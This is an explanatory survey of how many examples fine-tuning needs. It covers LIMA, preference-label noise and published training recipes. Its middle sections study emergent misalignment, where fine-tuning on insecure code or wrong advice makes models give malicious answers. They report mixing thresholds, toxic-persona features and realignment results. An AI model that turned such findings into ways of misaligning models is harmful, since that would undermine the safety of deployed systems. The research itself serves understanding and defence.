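Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without any preference data. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

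The count of 1,000 examples is a little misleading. The answers contain about 685,000 tokens, and the model learns to predict each one, so an example carries far more information than a yes-or-no label. Training also went over the data several times.

When Zhou and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind, the average grade that ChatGPT gave its answers stayed level. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. The single-index model predicts that adding examples has little effect once their number is well above the effective dimension, though the grading scale could also be too coarse to show small improvements.

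Adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45% to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The model could already hold a conversation to some extent before this addition, which suggests that the new examples strengthened an existing ability.

Reasoning tasks fit the hypothesis less well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific examples gave much better results. Raghavendra, who worked on that paper, concludes from more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs that a small number of examples teaches a model to reason in steps, and that further examples keep improving it, though the gains get smaller and require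 a lot of data. So a few examples can set the format, but accuracy depends on which examples developers choose and keeps improving as they add more.

### Six thousand bad examples

Emergent misalignment is a more demanding test of the idea, because the training data have little to do with the behaviour that changes. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf reports that it did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 fixed in advance. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed the effect.

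Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, again with 6,000 examples each. Correct advice on the same subjects did not misalign the model. They then mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Wrong answers had to make up 75% of the code examples to cause mild misalignment, but only 25% of the health examples.

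If good and bad examples had equal and opposite effects, the model's behavior would change when 50% of the examples were bad. In the health experiment it changed at a lower percentage, probably because the model already gives good advice, so good examples produce little gradient while each bad one produces a lot.

The examples also differ in how much harm they do. When *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removes 20% of the harmful examples, the misalignment rate falls by 5 percentage points or rises by 10, depending on which ones it removes. The number of examples is therefore a rough measure even within one dataset, whereas the theorems assume that every example comes from the same distribution and that only the number matters.

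The effect is also less general than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 code examples and compared insecure with secure code. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, but that advice is much closer in content to the test questions about harm and safety.

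Some of the measured misalignment may be general damage from fine-tuning. *Position* (2026) reports that training on harmless data about aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned, and training on harmless data about scatological preferences made 4.5% misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that even the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that training has found a "misaligned" direction, while rates of 20–40% are harder to explain as general damage.

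### How few good examples undo it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with insecure code and trained it on correct examples. After 140 examples (35 steps of four each), training on secure code had reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct advice about a different subject, health, reduced them to 0.5%.

The figure of 6,000 is the size of the dataset, not an estimate of the fewest examples needed to misalign a model, so it doesn't show that misaligning a model takes 40 times as much data as restoring it. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models, misalignment appeared soon after about 1,000 examples.

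Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a more serious reason for caution. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when training on risky advice resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again.

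Answer length is easy for a model to learn, so a handful of examples can change it. The count of 40 probably reflects how quickly the model learned a new answer length more than how quickly it recovered its values. The same problem could affect any experiment in which good and bad answers differ in form.

### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

The small numbers would make sense if fine-tuning strengthened something already in the model. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features, in this case chosen from 2.1 million. They fitted it on pretraining text, without using the misaligned models. They then tested the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, by adding each feature's direction to the model's vectors. Ten features controlled misalignment most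 strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it misaligned the original GPT-4o, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

Nadaf ran a similar test on the persona subspace of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing this subspace during fine-tuning had prevented misalignment. Adding it to the model without any fine-tuning caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot show that pretraining created it.

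*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports evidence that the directions stay in place after training. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of its answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the model before this training raised the trained model's honesty above the original level.

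A model's state before fine-tuning also helps predict which questions will produce bad answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's internal vectors for hundreds of test questions before the harmful training. A simple regression on these vectors explained 20–50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after training. Some of the rest must come from the training data, since different datasets affected different questions.

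These findings don't reduce misalignment to one direction. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) finds that harmful training strengthens features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to bypass restrictions, and weakens features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the weakened features realigns a model, but suppressing many of them in the original model does little to misalign it. If all these features lay on one axis, suppressing them should misalign a model as effectively as strengthening them realigns it.

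An overall misalignment rate can hide this variety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in what they do wrong. A sum of several single-index parts therefore describes misalignment better than a single index does.

### Does the model turn abruptly?

A search phase would show up as little change over many examples, followed by rapid change. In 2025, Turner and colleagues trained the smallest possible low-rank adapter, a rank-1 correction to a single weight matrix, and reported that its direction turned sharply at one point. Wang and colleagues, summarizing this work, report up to 40% misaligned answers from models with as few as 14 billion parameters, so a rank-1 change can be enough to cause misalignment.

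Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce the turn by comparing, at each step, the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five. They found a sharp change of direction near step 200 in the first round of harmful training, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds, the direction swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse.

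Schreiber and Goldstein tracked the models' behaviour rather than their weights. In the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment barely changed until step 8 and then fell sharply. The table shows the last checkpoint at which each affected model was still aligned. The example counts assume 128 examples per step.

| Model | Seed | Last aligned step | Examples seen | Share of the coding task learned |
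|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 1,000 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 3,100 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 3,600 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 4,100 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 4,600 | 99% |

The last column is hard to reconcile with a search phase in the basic model, where a learner on the plateau has learned almost nothing about its task. These models had learned most of the coding task before their general behaviour changed. The difference between the two Qwen3-235B runs resembles the luck involved in leaving a plateau, but two seeds are too few to tell whether that is the cause.

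A staircase like those of Abbe and colleagues would fit better. The model would first learn to write insecure code, which would make a second, more general direction easier to learn. Alternatively, the adapter may go through its own search phase, as in the low-rank model of Nwemadji and colleagues.

The simplest explanation for the apparently late, sudden change in behaviour is a steady internal change with no plateau. Suppose that training raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer at a constant rate from −8 to 0. The probability of such an answer is then 0.03% at the start, 1.8% halfway through, 12% after three quarters of the training and 50% at the end.

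Several measurements support this. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly rose smoothly as the training loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce models that learned the advice equally well while staying better aligned.

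Nadaf measured how the first training step on insecure code changed a margin, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones on unrelated questions. The step raised the margin, and its direction had a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction that raises the margin fastest, which is small but over 6,000 times the value for a random direction. The first step also predicted how far the margin would move on different questions, with a correlation of 0.77–0.80, and this relationship had settled by step 20. A learner with a long plateau ahead of it should not show these early effects.

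However, the first training step on ordinary chat raised the margin at a slightly higher cosine than insecure code did, which means much of the initial slope is not specific to bad data. The fine-tuned models in this test also gave few misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version of the code gave slightly more than those trained on the insecure version.

A decisive test would track such a margin at every step in a model that later changes sharply, such as DeepSeek-V3.1. A steady rise would support the log-odds explanation, while a long flat stretch would suggest a search phase or a staircase.

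### How much of the model has to change

A different approach restricts how many numbers training can adjust. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) confined training to a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dimensions that gives good performance, for instance 90% of what full fine-tuning achieves. For RoBERTa, an early language model, 200 dimensions were enough for the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Pretraining lowered the intrinsic dimension, which also tended to be lower in larger models.

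Intrinsic dimension differs from the effective dimension D, which concerns the vectors that represent texts. A random 200-dimensional subspace of 100 million weights contains only about 0.14% of the length of any given direction. If fine-tuning had to find one particular change to the weights, a random subspace would almost certainly miss it, so the result means that a great many different changes work. It still suggests that few examples could be enough, because the data have to determine only 200 numbers.

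Newer estimates are lower still. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which then reached 91% on school mathematics problems. Training on written solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same result. A plausible reason is that the model also learns the wording of written solutions, which takes up room in the update, while a reward depends only on the outcome.

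*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given performance. Programs of a few kilobytes can adapt pretrained models to mathematics, translation and instruction following. Across training checkpoints, pretraining makes strong performance possible, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, while post-training reduces the length to less than a kilobyte. Since 8,000 yes-or-no labels can hold at most a kilobyte, the result is compatible with fine-tuning on a few thousand labels, but it does not show that gradient descent uses labels that efficiently.

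The theory concerns the number of examples that pretraining saves. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI called this the effective data transferred, meaning the extra data a model trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one. In the single-index model, pretraining can save examples by providing a better starting point or by lowering the effective dimension, so a large saving alone doesn't show which one happened.

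### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, which we would not expect if pretraining only made useful directions more prominent. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a test of scientific reasoning. It was roughly level with a checkpoint pretrained on half as much text. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

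The slowdown that Nwemadji and colleagues derived for low-rank fine-tuning is one possible explanation, and Springer and colleagues give another. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Beyond a certain point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

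Adding noise involves no labels and no search for a direction, so a longer search phase cannot explain that experiment. The two explanations also suggest opposite remedies. If the search is slow, a developer should train for longer or take larger steps, but if the weights have become fragile, larger steps make the model forget more. Springer and colleagues had already chosen the best learning rate for each OLMo checkpoint, and performance still declined. The evidence from language models therefore favours fragility, but it does not show whether extra pretraining also delays learning.

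## What published training recipes report

Developers who describe how they trained a model usually say how many examples they used. That number was enough for their purpose, but it doesn't establish the minimum or the effect of noise, because recipes also differ in base model, prompts, training method and tests.

In the best-known early recipes, people supplied the labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat models. The Allen Institute for AI has since published full recipes, including the data, in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused most of the Olmo 3 recipe.

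In the table, demonstrations are example answers that the model learns to imitate. A dash means that AI models supplied the comparisons, so there is no agreement between human annotators to report.

| Model | Date | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Source of the comparisons | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | 12,725 | Rankings of 4–9 answers to 33,207 prompts | People | 72.6% |
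| Llama 2 Chat | July 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091, plus 1.5 million from public datasets | Mostly people | 0.37–0.55 (Gwet's AC2) |
| Tülu 3 8B | November 2024 | 939,344 | 271,409 | AI judge (GPT-4o) | – |
| Tülu 3 70B | November 2024 | 939,344 | 334,302 | AI judge (GPT-4o) | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | December 2025 | 2,253,916 | 200,000 | Larger model's answer assumed better | – |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | December 2025 | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | Same assumption, plus an AI judge (GPT-4.1) | – |
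| *Alignment Pretraining* models | January 2026 | 2.1 million | 150,000 | As in Olmo 3 | – |

A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so InstructGPT's reward model learned from between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The best-rated answer became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of these ratings at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or about 4 cents per prompt, and proposes a cheaper method that needs no judge. Olmo 3 uses this method for many of its pairs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes one answer, a 0.6-billion-parameter version writes the other, and the larger model's answer is assumed to be better.

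The number of demonstrations grew about 170-fold between InstructGPT and Olmo 3 Instruct, but the newer datasets also cover mathematics, programming and tool use. Only about 111,000 demonstrations in Tülu 3 and 110,000 in Olmo 3 Instruct concern safety or when to refuse. When the Tülu 3 developers left out the safety data, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills barely changed.

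### From agreement to a flip rate

If two labellers make errors at rate η, independently of each other and of the pair in front of them, they agree on a share a = 1 − 2η(1 − η) of the pairs. Solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2.

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. With this agreement rate as a, 2a − 1 is 0.452. Its square root, 1 − 2η, is 0.672, so η is 16.4%. The noise factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is therefore 1/0.452, or about 2.2.

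*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat some of their own comparisons after three days.

| Labellers | Agreement | Flip rate η | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 16.4% | 2.2 |
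| InstructGPT, labellers who produced no training data | 77.3% | 13.1% | 1.8 |
| Experts on research reports | 71.4% | 17.3% | 2.3 |
| The same people after three days | 68.0% | 20.0% | 2.8 |

The formula does not apply to Llama 2's figure, which is measured with Gwet's AC2 and so corrects for chance. The raters also used a seven-point scale, and they were evaluating finished models rather than labelling training data.

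With the noise factor applied, InstructGPT's 33,207 comparisons are equivalent to about 15,000 correct ones, if each ranking counts as a single comparison. Counting every pair would give roughly ten times as many, but Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from the same ranking were strongly correlated. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

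In 4,096 dimensions, a simple averaging learner needs 6,400 correct comparisons to come within 45 degrees of the hidden direction. Even the lower count is more than twice that. With 15,000 correct comparisons, the learner would come within about 33 degrees.

The reward models' measured accuracy is compatible with this estimate. They correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were not trained on. If 16.4% of those choices were wrong at random, the models picked the better response about 79% of the time, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The match could be a coincidence, because nobody knows the effective dimension of InstructGPT's reward model. If it was about 100, sampling noise would explain only a small part of the error.

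Two experts who make independent errors agree with each other less often than either agrees with the truth, so a model can match one expert more often than a second expert does. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy. By the same arithmetic, if that agreement reflects independent errors at a rate of 17.3%, a perfect model would match a single expert 83% of the time. The limit is 71.4% only if experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on all the others.

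### How far the errors are from independent

Labellers make more mistakes on pairs where they only slightly prefer one answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their clear preferences but only 58.6% of their slight ones. Similarly, the helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* predicted 80.7% of choices when the labeller had called one answer "significantly better", but 54.7% when the difference was negligible.

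In the extreme case, labellers would always be right on some pairs and guess at random on the rest. An agreement of 72.6% would then mean they guess on 55% of the pairs. If the guessed pairs are otherwise like the others, the noise factor is 4.9 instead of 2.2. If the guessed pairs are the ones with the smallest differences along the hidden direction, the factor is only 1.8 for a learner that averages the product of label and difference. A developer can't tell from the agreement figure alone which of these values applies.

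Shared errors are a bigger problem because they raise agreement. Suppose InstructGPT's labellers all followed a rule that was wrong on 10% of pairs, and also made random errors 16.4% of the time. They would still agree on 72.6% of pairs, but about 23% of their labels would be wrong.

Repeating the comparisons doesn't expose such errors either, since a person who favours long answers will probably favour them again. The 68% figure suggests that much of the disagreement between people is random, but it rests on only 75 comparisons.

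OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers agreed with each other on which of four texts to choose about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The labellers may have been less careful, which more labels would help offset, or they may have consistently applied a different standard, which more labels would not correct.

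### Changing the amount within one recipe

A few developers varied the number of comparisons while keeping most of the recipe fixed. Meta's reward models were still improving when collection ended, after more than a million comparisons. This is hard to explain with a single hidden direction. Even with an effective dimension of 4,096, a million comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors would bring the averaging learner within about 9 degrees of it, and further data would add little. But Meta collected the data in weekly batches and used newer models to write the answers over time, so later batches also included new kinds of answers.

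The Tülu 3 developers found that adding comparisons on new prompts improved the model, but adding more pairs on the same prompts did not. They started with 64,000 prompts, each with four rated answers. Forming more pairs from the same answers increased the dataset to 383,000 comparisons, but the average score stayed about the same. The theory would suggest this result, because four answers have only three independent differences between them, and the extra pairs repeat any errors in the original ratings.

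They also compared five AI judges on the same 10,000 prompts. The resulting models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3, so the choice of judge hardly mattered. Small differences in random error would have little effect at this scale. For example, a judge with a 15% flip rate needs only about 30% more labels than one with a 10% flip rate. This comparison can't detect biases that all five judges share.

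Olmo 3's scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000–100,000 comparisons. Further comparisons did not raise these scores and sometimes lowered them, while performance on competition mathematics was still improving. The developers therefore chose the dataset size by testing several, as they would choose a learning rate.

Random errors alone would not produce such a decline. A systematic error could, just as a student can come close to the target before it moves on to match a flawed supervisor. The developers found one such error in their data, where preferred answers tended to be longer. In a fifth of the pairs made by the larger-versus-smaller rule, the preferred answer was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. They removed conversational pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, which made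 the model's answers shorter.

The decline could also have occurred because each additional comparison adds training, which moves the model further from its starting point. *Olmo 3* describes the problem as too much optimization.

### When fewer labels were better

Meta set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources and trained on several thousand higher-quality ones it had commissioned. *Llama 2* reports that results "notably improved", but gives no figures for the comparison. Meta stopped after 27,540 demonstrations, partly because the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. This agrees with the experiment on LIMA, which used 1,000 examples.

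Tülu 3 reports the opposite conclusion about quantity. The model's average score kept rising up to the full set of 939,344 demonstrations, with especially large gains in school mathematics, although its score on a test of truthfulness fell. The project had a broader aim than Meta's, so the different conclusion is unsurprising.

Selection can reduce the number of comparisons too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) assembled a mixture of 170,000 comparisons from several public datasets. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on it averaged 65.6 on one group of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 after training on Tülu's larger set. The mixture's labels may not be more accurate, since the change in prompts could also explain the higher score.

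The largest documented reduction in training data comes from Google's advertising business. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) compared about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with a few hundred expert labels for detecting unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. A language model first labelled a large pool of advertisements. The researchers then grouped similar advertisements and looked for close neighbours with different labels. Pairs of experts judged these cases, and the researchers trained the model on the results. They repeated this process five or six times.

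Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives kappa for the larger of their two models, which had 3.25 billion parameters.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled training examples | 400–450 | 250 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement between crowd and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
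| Model trained on 100,000 crowd labels, agreement with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Model trained on expert labels, agreement with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |

These experiments reduced the training set by a factor of about 200 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which the article gives no detailed results. The process used another 150–250 expert-labelled examples for evaluation. Good labels did not help a 1.8-billion-parameter model, which did equally badly with either kind.

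Random errors cannot explain the improvement. When the two classes are about equally common, kappa equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, or (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂) for two labellers with flip rates η₁ and η₂. On the easier task, this gives flip rates of 5% for experts and 17% for the crowd. After correcting for noise, the 100,000 crowd labels would be equivalent to about 43,000 correct ones, and the 450 expert labels to about 365. The crowd data should therefore have been over 100 times more informative, and the ratio is about the same for the harder task.

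The crowd workers may have applied a different rule from the experts. About 95% of the crowd labels were "benign", compared with about 60% of the expert labels. Because so few crowd labels were positive, more than half of them would be wrong if crowd workers had wrongly flagged just 3% of the benign advertisements.

The experts also labelled examples near the boundary between the classes, where a label can be most informative. Krause and Chang changed the labellers, the examples and the class balance at once. They could have separated these causes by asking crowd workers to label the few hundred selected advertisements and experts to label an equal number chosen at random.
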